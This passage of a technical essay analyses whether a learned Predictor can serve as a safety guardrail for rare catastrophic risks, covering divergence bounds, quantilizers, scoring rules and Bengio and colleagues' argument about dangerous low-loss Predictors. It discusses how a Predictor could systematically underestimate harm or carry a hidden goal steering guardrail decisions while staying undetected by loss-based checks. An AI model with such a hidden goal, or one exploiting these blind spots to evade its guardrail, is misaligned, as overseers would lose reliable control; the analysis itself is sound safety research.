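| Squared Hellinger | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000047 |
| Chi-squared | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.095 |
| Rényi, order 100 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| Max-divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

Max-divergence is the only measure whose required bound stays the same as the event becomes rarer. But bounding it over a whole distribution is very demanding, because it is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to even one possible outcome. For a guardrail, it would be enough to limit p/q for the harmful events it checks.

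### Multiplicative guarantees in other fields

Several other fields have had to control the ratio between two probabilities. Their methods show what a guarantee of this kind usually depends on.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm publishes. Let P and Q be the distributions of the algorithm's output on two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) for every event E and every such pair of datasets. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* expresses this condition as a max-divergence of at most ε.

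A simple example is a survey in which people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.75 and otherwise lie. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Reducing ε to 0.1 would make the survey less accurate, because people would tell the truth only 52.5 per cent of the time, and it would need far more respondents to produce a useful estimate. The guarantee also assumes that the designer controls the randomness, as a survey designer does by choosing how often people lie. Nobody chooses the gap between a neural network's answer and the Bayesian posterior.

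Many private algorithms meet only a weaker condition, P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ, which lets P(E) exceed the ratio limit by up to δ. The smallest q this allows is e^(−ε)(p − δ), or zero if δ is larger than p. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, there is no positive lower bound on q for a one-in-a-million event. With δ = 10⁻⁷, q is at least 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. A developer who reads that a guarantee is "multiplicative" should therefore check for an additive term and compare it with τ.

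Lattice cryptography builds encryption and digital signatures on geometric problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Its security proofs often assume that software draws random numbers from an ideal distribution, but real software draws from a slightly different one. The proof therefore has to show that an attack that almost never works against the ideal version also almost never works against the real one.

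Suppose the attack succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ in the ideal case. A proof based on total variation, which cryptographers call statistical distance, adds the distance to that probability, so the distance itself has to be around 2⁻¹²⁸. A proof based on Rényi divergence can accept a much larger discrepancy. If P is the real distribution and Q the ideal one, the inequality for Rényi divergence rearranges to

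p ≤ (qe^D)^((α−1)/α)

With D = 0.1, the attack's chance of success against the real software is at most about 2⁻⁶⁴ for order 2 and 2⁻¹²⁷ for order 100. The weaker exponent is one drawback of the method. Another is that the divergence adds up over independent draws, so a system that makes a million of them needs a D of 10⁻⁷ for each to keep the total at 0.1. The method also helps little with attacks that already succeed about half the time, such as guessing which of two messages someone encrypted, because order 2 would only limit their chance of success to 0.74. The most important limitation is that the method requires knowing both distributions well enough to calculate D. Cryptographers can do this because they specify the ideal distribution and write the sampler, but the developer of a predictor usually can't calculate the posterior.

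**Quantilizers** limit how many times more likely an AI system is to take an action than some trusted behaviour would be. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them as a safer alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by score, and samples from the top fraction f.

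If f is one per cent, the quantilizer makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An action with a base probability of one in a million can then have a probability of at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if a catastrophic action scores highest, and nobody has to identify the dangerous actions in advance. But it assumes that the base distribution is safe enough for a hundredfold increase in risk to be acceptable. A larger f reduces the possible increase in risk, but it also makes the choices less selective, which lowers performance. Repeated use also weakens the limit. With f at ten per cent, a particular sequence of six separate choices can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

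**Imitation learning** can also be designed to keep rare events rare. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) say they give the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, as earlier results covered only behaviour in the limit. They recommend the theory for cases with "particular concern for keeping unlikely events unlikely". The imitator learns from a demonstrator while both act in the same environment, and hands control to the demonstrator when it is uncertain. The method assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers, and it takes up the demonstrator's time.

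Imitation and quantilization both limit risk relative to a reference, so a guardrail couldn't use either to determine whether a particular patch has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. If the person being imitated would install the patch, an accurate imitator would install it too.

### The accuracy claims for the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues base their 2026 case for the Predictor's accuracy on the assumption that, as training continues, both a margin δ and the share of deployment questions on which |q − p| exceeds δ shrink to zero. The margin is additive, so for any one question it has the same effect as a bound on total variation.

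Claim 4.18 in their paper applies this margin to decisions about intervals. Suppose the Predictor's error is at most δ on all but a share β of questions. Outside that share, if the Predictor reports a value between l + δ and h − δ, the correct probability lies between l and h. A guardrail needs only the upper limit, so it can set h to the threshold τ and release an action when the reported value q is below τ − δ. If τ is one in a million and δ is 9 × 10⁻⁷, only reports below 10⁻⁷ qualify, and if δ is 10⁻⁶ or more, no report does.

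The share β must also be around 10⁻⁶ to keep the average risk near τ, unless the developer has some other limit on how dangerous the exceptional questions can be. If β is one in a thousand and nothing limits the risk on those questions, they alone could raise the average risk to one in a thousand per question, even if the risk from every other release is below one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is distributional and that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because dangerous actions may also be rare. If only one question in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, a β of one in 10,000 allows errors on all of them.

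Their argument for the claim contains another idea that could avoid the problem with small numbers. The system could query the Predictor on whether the posterior probability of catastrophe is below one in a million, instead of querying it for the probability itself. Given the prior and the data, that statement is either true or false. In the running example it is false, so the correct answer is zero. Even a loose additive guarantee would then rule out an answer of 0.99, because its additive error would be 0.99 instead of 0.0001.

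The difficulty is then in answering the new question, because the Predictor can't just look up the posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect its answer to reflect uncertainty caused by limited computing power. Even an answer of 0.99 wouldn't be enough to justify a release. If the remaining one per cent corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁴, it contributes 10⁻⁶ to the expected risk, which is the whole threshold.

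Proposition 4.14 concerns what the paper calls epistemic caution. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it reports less than ρ/2 when the correct probability is more than ρ, or makes the corresponding mistake near 1. According to the proposition, the share of such failures shrinks to zero with training. Near zero, every failure is an underestimate by more than a factor of two, so the definition suits a guardrail. The running example is a failure for every ρ between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴.

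A designer can match this definition to the threshold by setting ρ to 2τ. The guardrail then fails when it releases an action whose correct probability is more than twice the threshold. The definition doesn't count wrong releases with p between τ and 2τ, but those have an expected loss of at most B, the benefit of one action.

The proof, however, relies on the additive margin. Every failure has an additive error above ρ/2, so the share of failures must shrink to zero once δ is below ρ/2. That again means a δ below one in a million for ρ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and below 5 × 10⁻⁷ for ρ = 10⁻⁶. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A Predictor that reported 0.01 for every one-in-a-million risk would have a large additive error without failing in this sense, although a guardrail would then block many harmless actions.

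Bengio and colleagues answer that δ falls as computing power increases, and that conservative margins and abstention can cover the remaining error. This works in the limit of unlimited training. If the correct probability is 10⁻⁴ and the reported value converges to it, p/q converges to 1 and the distinction between additive and relative error disappears. Their fallback safety argument also concerns this limit, where a Predictor that approaches the posterior is safe if a guardrail using the posterior itself is safe.

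A developer has to stop training at some point, though, and the paper gives no rate at which δ falls. It excludes corrections for finite data and computing power from its scope and leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. Suppose a Predictor has a δ of 0.01 and needs to reach 10⁻⁶. If δ fell in inverse proportion to computing power, that would take 10,000 times as much computing power. If it fell with the square root, it would take 100 million times as much, and if it fell with the tenth root, 10⁴⁰ times. All three rates are compatible with the assumption that δ eventually goes to zero.

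Subtracting a margin from the threshold gives no guarantee if the designer has to guess δ. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future systems could include an estimator of the error in the predicted risk and adjust the guardrail accordingly. At a threshold of one in a million, that estimator would have to resolve errors smaller than one in a million to be useful.

A margin in log-odds would suit the threshold much better. If the log-odds error were at most η on all but a share β of questions, the guardrail could release any action with a reported probability below about τe^(−η), which is the threshold divided by the largest error factor, e^η. The same η would work for any small threshold. A log-odds margin would also suit the paper's log-odds release rule, which compares two estimates by their ratio. But the convergence assumption doesn't provide such an η at any finite stage of training.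 As long as δ is at least one in a million, a Predictor can satisfy the additive bound and still report an arbitrarily small probability for a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

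## What a low average loss says about tiny probabilities

A developer who has no proven bound on a Predictor's error can still measure its training loss. For yes-or-no questions this is usually log loss, which is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. A report of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of 16.1 nats if the catastrophe happens and almost zero if it doesn't. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster's expected loss is lowest when the report equals the correct probability. A Predictor with the lowest possible expected loss on every question would have no relative error, but one extremely close to that minimum can still underestimate a risk by a factor of a thousand.

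### The excess loss on one question

If the correct probability is p and the Predictor reports q, its expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Someone who reported p would still have an expected loss of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), because the outcome is uncertain. The difference is the excess loss, the part that comes from the wrong report. It equals the two-outcome KL divergence. When p and q are tiny, the divergence's term for "no catastrophe" is very close to q − p, so

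excess loss ≈ p ln(p/q) − p + q

In the running example, where p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻⁷, the excess is 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

We can derive that number by considering 10,000 actions like this one. On average, one of them causes a catastrophe, and on that one the report of 10⁻⁷ has a loss 6.9 nats higher than the correct report. On each of the other 9,999, its loss is about 0.0001 nats lower, because the Predictor was more confident that nothing would happen. Those reductions add up to about one nat, which leaves a net increase of 5.9 nats over 10,000 actions. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 actions causes a catastrophe, in which case the bad report has a lower loss than the correct one.

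Questions about dangerous actions may be rare in training. If they make up one in 10,000 of the training mixture and the Predictor is perfect on everything else, the thousandfold underestimate raises the average loss by 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the report and the outcome (1 or 0), changes even less. Its excess is exactly (p − q)², which is about 10⁻⁸ on the dangerous question and 10⁻¹² averaged over the mixture.

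### Underestimates cost less than overestimates

The next table shows the excess loss for different reported probabilities when the correct probability, p, is one in a million. The log loss column is in multiples of p.

| Report | Error | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 times too low | 5.9p | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 times too low | 3.6p | 9.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 times too low | 1.4p | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
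| 10⁻⁵ | 10 times too high | 6.7p | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 times too high | 94p | 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 times too high | 992p | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Log loss penalises a thousandfold overestimate about 168 times as much as a thousandfold underestimate, and the Brier score penalises it a million times as much. For a guardrail, however, the underestimate is more harmful. The log loss penalty for underestimating also grows slowly, increasing by only 4.5p, where p is the true probability, when a tenfold underestimate becomes a thousandfold one.

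The expected loss is still lowest at q = p, so it doesn't favour low reports when the Predictor can compute the correct probability. The problem arises when the Predictor gives the same report for questions it can't distinguish. Suppose 999 actions each have a risk of 10⁻⁷ and one has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The single report with the lowest average loss is the average risk, about 2 × 10⁻⁷. That is twice the actual risk of the 999 safer actions but only 1/500 of the actual risk of the dangerous one, so a guardrail with a threshold of one in a million allows all 1,000. Learning to recognise the dangerous action would lower the average loss by only 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

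### From the average to a single question

Suppose a developer knows that the average excess loss is at most 0.001 nats. (In practice this is hard to know, because the training software reports the total loss, and nobody knows how much of it even a perfect Predictor would have.) If all the questions were about actions with a risk of 10⁻⁴, the Predictor could underestimate every risk a thousandfold and stay within that limit, since each underestimate would produce an excess loss of only 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ nats.

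What the average does limit is the share of questions with a large excess. The excess on a question is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

share of questions with an excess of at least t ≤ average excess / t

With an average of 0.001, at most one per cent of questions can have an excess of 0.1 nats or more. For a fair coin, an excess that large means a report below about 0.29 or above 0.71. For the running example, t is 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the inequality gives a limit of 169 per cent, so it doesn't restrict how many questions can have an excess of that size.

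A developer could work backwards from the guarantee they want. Suppose dangerous questions make up one in 10,000 of the mixture, and the developer wants the Predictor to make the running example's error on at most one per cent of them. Such errors can then affect at most one question in a million overall. Markov's inequality guarantees this only if the average excess is below 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. If the correct probabilities are 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, the average excess must be a hundred times smaller.

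Markov's inequality describes the worst case, in which all the excess loss falls on the dangerous questions. A real Predictor may spread its errors more evenly, but we can't tell from the average loss whether it does. The average also depends on how often each kind of question appears in training. If dangerous questions are ten times as common in deployment as in training, errors on them may be ten times as common.

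### How small a difference a developer could measure

We can look for the error by comparing the Predictor with a more accurate one on new questions whose outcomes are known. If every test question is like the running example, the correct Predictor's loss is lower by 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ nats on average, but the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats, because almost all the penalty comes from the rare catastrophes. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, the test needs about 55,000 questions, of which five or six would end in catastrophe. If only one in 10,000 test questions is dangerous, the test needs about 550 million questions.

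Those figures assume that the two Predictors agree on every other question, which two separately trained networks never would. If their losses on ordinary questions differed randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the test would need about 115 billion questions. A systematic difference would be worse, because more questions wouldn't remove it. For example, if one training run ended with an average loss 0.001 nats below another's, that gap would be about 17,000 times the rise caused by the thousandfold underestimate.

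Software may be unable to record the rise of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ nats in the average loss. In the common 32-bit number format, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, twice the size of the rise. Storing the loss with more digits would solve that problem but wouldn't reduce the sampling noise. Reporting the loss on dangerous questions separately would help much more, because ordinary questions would no longer dilute it, though the developer would still need enough dangerous questions with known outcomes.

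Researchers who forecast other quantities have the same difficulty. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates neural networks that predict whole distributions from data in tables. It notes that judging forecasts of rare events can require large samples, even with a suitable score. It also warns that two forecasts can have similar expected scores but different tails, the parts of a distribution that cover extreme values.

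### A limit on every proper scoring rule

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that the same warning applies to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, not just log loss, and even to rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Their theorem concerns forecasts of a quantity, such as how long a service outage will last. For any tolerance, however small, some forecast has an expected score within that tolerance of the best possible but overstates the probability of extreme values by a factor that grows without limit as the values become more extreme.

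The proof mixes the two distributions. Let M be a forecast that follows F with a small probability λ and G otherwise, and let S(A, B) be the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores better. Because the scoring rule is proper, no forecast beats the correct one, so

S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M) and S(F, F) ≤ S(M, F)

An outcome drawn from M comes from F with probability λ and from G with probability 1 − λ, so each side of the first inequality is a weighted average of the scores under F and G:

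(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F)

Replacing S(M, F) with S(F, F), which is no larger, and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left side is the excess score of the forecast M. The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the excess shrinks to zero as λ does. But the tail of M is at least λ times the tail of F. Far enough out, that product exceeds the tail of G by any chosen factor, however small λ is.

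The bad forecast in the theorem has too heavy a tail, which would be the safer mistake for a guardrail. The same inequalities also cover the dangerous mistake, too light a tail. If M is correct and a forecaster reports G, the excess is at most λ times the same bracket.

Suppose the length of an outage after a software patch usually follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. But with probability 10⁻⁴, the patch causes a different fault, for which the chance of an outage longer than x hours is 1/x² (for x above 1). A forecaster who leaves out the second fault has an excess log loss of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats. Yet the forecaster's probability of an outage longer than 30 hours is 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the correct probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than a million times higher.

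Brehmer and Strokorb also show that some tail properties have no suitable scoring function. Statisticians call a property elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected value only at the correct answer. The mean is elicitable, but the worst possible value is not. To see why, suppose the worst outage is 10 hours under G and 100 hours under F, and that some scoring function did have its lowest expected value only at the correct answer. As λ, the weight on F in the mixture, rises from 0 to 1, the difference in expected score between "10" and "100" changes linearly, from favouring "10" to favouring "100", so the two answers must tie at some λ in between. But the worst case under the mixture is 100 hours for every λ above zero, so "100" should have the lower expected score at that λ too.

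Combining the answers to several questions doesn't generally help either. It works for the variance, which isn't elicitable itself but can be computed from two properties that are, the mean and the mean of the squares. But for many tail properties, including common measures of how heavy a tail is, Brehmer and Strokorb prove under mild conditions that no finite set of well-behaved questions is enough.

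A guardrail has to estimate the probability of one specified event, which is easier than estimating these properties. That probability is a kind of mean, and log loss elicits it, so a Predictor with enough data and training could learn it. Brehmer and Strokorb note that less extreme tail properties, such as high quantiles, are also easier to elicit, though scores may still vary too much to be useful at practical sample sizes. Their theorem matters more to a designer who hopes that a Predictor with good scores on ordinary failures will also predict the size of the worst ones correctly.

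### How language models misjudge rare sequences

Checking whether trained networks make such errors requires knowing the correct probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then treated the text it generated as an artificial language to be learned, so they could calculate the exact probability of any sequence of words.

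They trained new models, including several sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older type of neural network), on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 more. For each test sequence, they compared the logarithm of the model's probability with the logarithm of the correct one, so their error measure is the negative logarithm of the error factor p/q. The models underestimated the probabilities of most test sequences, and the rarer the sequence, the worse the underestimate. The medium GPT-2 did slightly better than the small one, but the difference was usually within the margin of error.

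After about five passes through the training data, the medium GPT-2 gave almost exactly the right probability to the sequences it had trained on, both rare and common, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sequences. To test whether more data would help, LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sequences, drawing 500,000 fresh ones for each of 60 rounds. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off without disappearing.

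The model had assigned the missing probability to malformed text. The researchers made up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words or parts of words. With more edits, the model went from underestimating the sequences' probabilities to overestimating them. The underestimation was also worse when the artificial language was more predictable.

Any imperfect model would tend to underestimate probabilities on this test because of how the researchers chose the sequences. The sequences come from the correct distribution, so the average logarithm of p/q over them is the KL divergence, which is positive unless the model is perfect. The more informative results are that the error grew with rarity and that 30 million sequences didn't remove it. The link with rarity may partly reflect length, though, since longer sequences are usually less probable and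 give small errors on each word more chances to add up.

The setting was in one way easier than real language, because most of the models had the same architecture as the one that generated the text. But LeBrun and colleagues note that their artificial language was probably less structured than a natural one, which could affect the results. The models were also very small by current standards. And the probability of an exact sequence isn't the probability of a catastrophe, which many different sequences might cause. A model could underestimate some of these and overestimate others, so that the errors partly cancel. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn its training examples almost perfectly and make systematic errors in one direction on rare cases outside its training data.

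### The argument from bands of equal loss

Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that a low-loss Predictor could be dangerous, but they argue that training is very unlikely to produce one. As before, a Predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment.

The argument sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. It then uses two quantities:

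- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. Training may also move Predictors from one band to another, but the overall fraction is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the largest fraction in any of them. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Unlike the paper's argument about unlimited training, this proof covers a Predictor whose training stops early.

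The difficult part is showing that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but with the same R_shell, a C_bad of a billion would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the kind of harm they consider requires many errors in specific places, and most Predictors with a given loss have their errors elsewhere. They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so the training signal does not select for dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if dangerousness correlated with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients.

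An appendix estimates how rare dangerous Predictors might be in a simplified case. It treats a Predictor's errors as a vector with a random direction in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, on average one per cent of the squared error falls in those 100. If a Predictor were dangerous only when at least ten per cent fell there, the appendix's formula would put the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³¹³.

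### Where the loss hardly changes

The simplified case assumes that errors are equally likely to point in every direction. According to Remark B.4 in the paper, the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along "flat, high-volume directions of the loss landscape", directions in which a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

Log loss changes very little when a Predictor underestimates a tiny probability. For small errors, the excess loss is about ½p(1 − p) times the square of the log-odds error. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 10⁻⁴ in the running example, so the loss there is 2,500 times flatter. For a one-in-a-million risk, it is 250,000 times flatter. For larger underestimates, the excess loss grows more slowly than this formula implies, in proportion to the log-odds error rather than its square. Reporting 0.525 for a fair coin has an excess loss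 of 0.00125 nats. A Predictor could underestimate a risk of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of about 700,000 and have the same excess loss.

Two Predictors in the same band can therefore differ enormously on the questions a guardrail relies on. This doesn't prove that R_shell is large. The paper doesn't commit to log loss, and the fraction of dangerous Predictors depends on how random weights determine answers, not on log-odds alone. Bengio and colleagues also note that a network whose initial log-odds are near zero starts with reports near 0.5, far from a dangerous underestimate. But the figure of 10⁻³¹³ depends on harmful errors having no special advantage, and under log loss they would have one.

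The flatness casts doubt on another part of the case. Bengio and colleagues describe a hidden goal that steers many guardrail decisions as "high-loss, coordinated behavior". Whether the loss is high depends on the correct probabilities. Their design requires harm questions to have a non-negligible weight in training, so suppose the weight is one per cent. If the correct probability of harm is 0.5 on each question, underestimating all of them a thousandfold adds about 0.03 nats to the average loss, which a developer might notice. If the correct probability is 10⁻⁴, the same underestimates add 0.000006 nats. A Predictor could then misjudge every harm question in the training mixture and stay in almost the same band.

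### Whether anyone can check the argument

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest instead trying to disprove the claim that R_shell is small, by training many Predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if the search found none.

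Even this search would be hard. R_shell concerns networks with random weights, and hardly any of those have a loss as low as a trained network's, so generating random networks until enough fall in the right band is impractical. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states. Researchers would also need a way to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The paper defines danger by the correct posterior, so they would have to search in a smaller problem where they can calculate the posterior or a substitute for it.

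For C_bad, the paper proposes a more practical test. Researchers would choose a stand-in for the dangerous group and check whether gradients, remaining errors or other information available to the training software can be used to distinguish its members from other Predictors with the same loss. If so, training might concentrate on the dangerous group by accident.

One candidate for such an accident is a general tendency to underestimate rare events. The models that LeBrun and colleagues trained had no goals concerning the sequences they misjudged, yet their errors were mostly in the same direction. The Predictor that can't tell one dangerous action from 999 safer ones would likewise underestimate the risk of every such dangerous action, for the same reason each time. Errors like these about harm could add up to the same result as deliberate coordination. The paper defines danger by the result,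 not by intent, so a Predictor that made them would count as dangerous if the total rise in risk were large enough. A small C_bad therefore requires both that the Predictor not be rewarded for causing harm and that ordinary training not make networks underestimate many rare harms at once.

The theorem also doesn't cover single honest mistakes like the one in the running example. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, as in the mental-health chatbot illustration, one in a hundred would release the patch. If there were 100 different dangerous actions and the errors were independent, about 63 per cent of Predictors would release at least one.

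## Training a predictor to be accurate in ratio

Under log loss, underestimating a one-in-10,000 risk by a factor of a thousand adds only 0.00059 nats to the expected loss. A developer can make such errors matter more by choosing a different loss or by increasing the share of catastrophes in the Predictor's training data. Neither change helps if the software's number format rounds the answer to zero.

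### Scoring rules as weights on thresholds

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that common proper scoring rules are combinations of simple decisions. Consider a guardrail that blocks an action if the reported probability q is at least some threshold t. Suppose the loss is t for blocking a harmless action and 1 − t for releasing a harmful one. If the correct probability is p, the expected loss is p(1 − t) for releasing the action and t(1 − p) for blocking it. The first exceeds the second by p − t.

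A scoring rule adds up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight ω(t) for each. If q is too low, the guardrail makes the wrong decision only at thresholds between q and p, so

excess loss = ∫ (p − t) ω(t) dt, from t = q to t = p

If q is too high, the integral runs from p to q and uses t − p instead. The next table shows the excess loss for three weights, one of which gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio p/q.

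| Weight ω(t) | Scoring rule | Excess loss when p and q are tiny | 1,000-fold underestimate of 10⁻⁴ | 1,000-fold underestimate of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squared error (halved) | (p − q)²/2 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1/[t(1 − t)] | Log loss | p ln(p/q) − p + q | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/t² | Itakura–Saito | p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 | 992 | 992 |

When the event becomes 100 times rarer, squared error falls by a factor of 10,000, log loss falls by a factor of 100, and Itakura–Saito loss stays the same. These relative changes matter more than the size of each loss, which means little by itself because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which report is best.

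The weights also correspond to different assumptions about harm and benefit. A wrong release loses C(p − τ), which equals B(p/τ − 1), where C is the harm from a catastrophe and B is the benefit of the action. For tiny probabilities, log loss adds up the first expression with C fixed, giving equal weight to every tenfold range of thresholds. Itakura–Saito loss adds up the second expression in the same way, with B fixed. Itakura–Saito loss therefore suits a developer who knows the benefit of a typical action but is unsure how many orders of magnitude worse a catastrophe would be.

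### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generalise these losses with the weight

ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α)

The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, and the small positive number ε keeps the loss finite when the report is zero. When ε is zero, the excess loss for a given error factor is proportional to p^(2−α). The table omits p^(2−α) and compares thousandfold errors in each direction.

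| α | Loss near zero | 1,000 times too low | 1,000 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 0.5 | 499,000 |
| 1 | Log loss | 5.9 | 992 |
| 1.5 | Balanced | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 992 | 5.9 |
| 3 | – | 499,000 | 0.5 |

The columns mirror each other because the penalty for an underestimate at α equals the penalty for an equally large overestimate at 3 − α. The two penalties therefore balance at α = 1.5, and any higher value penalises underestimates more. The imbalance depends on the size of the error. At α = 2, the penalty for an underestimate is 168 times the penalty for an overestimate when the error is a thousandfold, but only 4.8 times when it is tenfold, and the two are almost equal when the error is very small. A developer who wants a particular imbalance therefore has to choose the error factor at which it applies. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral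 comparisons between methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

Substituting s = t + ε in the integral shows that the new loss is the old one with ε added to both the correct and the reported probability. If ε is 10⁻¹¹, a report of zero for a one-in-a-million risk has the same penalty as an underestimate by a factor of about 100,000. Parulekar and Liu's rule of thumb for choosing ε is to divide the smallest correct probability in the test by the largest error factor of interest, then take one per cent of the result. For a smallest probability of 10⁻⁶ and a factor of 1,000, this gives 10⁻¹¹. A much larger ε would hide the differences the loss is supposed to measure.

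To average over events of different rarity, they multiply each event's loss by p^(α−2), which cancels the factor p^(2−α). An optional "rarity premium", γ, multiplies the loss by a further p^(−γ), so with γ = 1 an event ten times as rare counts ten times as much.

Parulekar and Liu point out that these weights give no incentive to misreport any individual probability, which is true if the estimator can give each event its own answer. But if a Predictor can't distinguish an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and has to report the same number for both, the weights change the best report. Any unweighted proper scoring rule makes the average, 5 × 10⁻⁵, the best report. With α = 1.5 and the weight p^(−0.5), the best report is 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower. Squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which isn't a proper scoring rule, gives the same answer. At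 α = 2 with no rarity premium, all the weights equal 1 and the best report is the average again, though no choice of α helps the Predictor tell the two events apart.

### Training on yes-or-no outcomes

Parulekar and Liu designed their loss for offline evaluation, in which researchers know the correct probabilities. A developer training a Predictor on past actions usually knows only whether each one ended in catastrophe, so they can't compute the weights p^(α−2), which depend on the correct probability p. If they replaced p with the Predictor's reported probability q, the Predictor could reduce its loss by changing the weight instead of improving its estimate. With log loss and a weight of 1/q, for example, it could reduce its loss by reporting risks that are far too high.

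Itakura–Saito loss needs no such weight, and its expected value is lowest at q = p. Up to a constant, the loss is 1/q + ln q after a catastrophe and ln q after a harmless action. But ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero, so a network that memorised one harmless training example could drive its total loss towards minus infinity. Buja and colleagues note that a loss has a lower limit only if its weight grows more slowly than 1/t² near zero, and they know of no proposed scoring rule that lacks a lower limit. Replacing t with t + ε in the weight restores the limit.

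The size of the training updates is also a problem. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) studies losses that combine a proper scoring rule with a link function, which relates a model's raw output to a probability. If the raw output is the log-odds and q is 10⁻⁷, the slope of log loss with respect to that output is about 1 in size after a catastrophe and 10⁻⁷ after a harmless action. For Itakura–Saito loss, the slopes are about 10⁷ and 1. Training would therefore make many moderate updates that lower the estimate and an occasional enormous one that raises it.

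Training software often limits the size of updates to keep the network stable. If it limited each push to 1,000, the upward pushes could balance the downward ones only for risks of at least one in a thousand. For any smaller risk, the log-odds would keep falling, and the predictor would underestimate the risk even though the loss was chosen to prevent underestimates.

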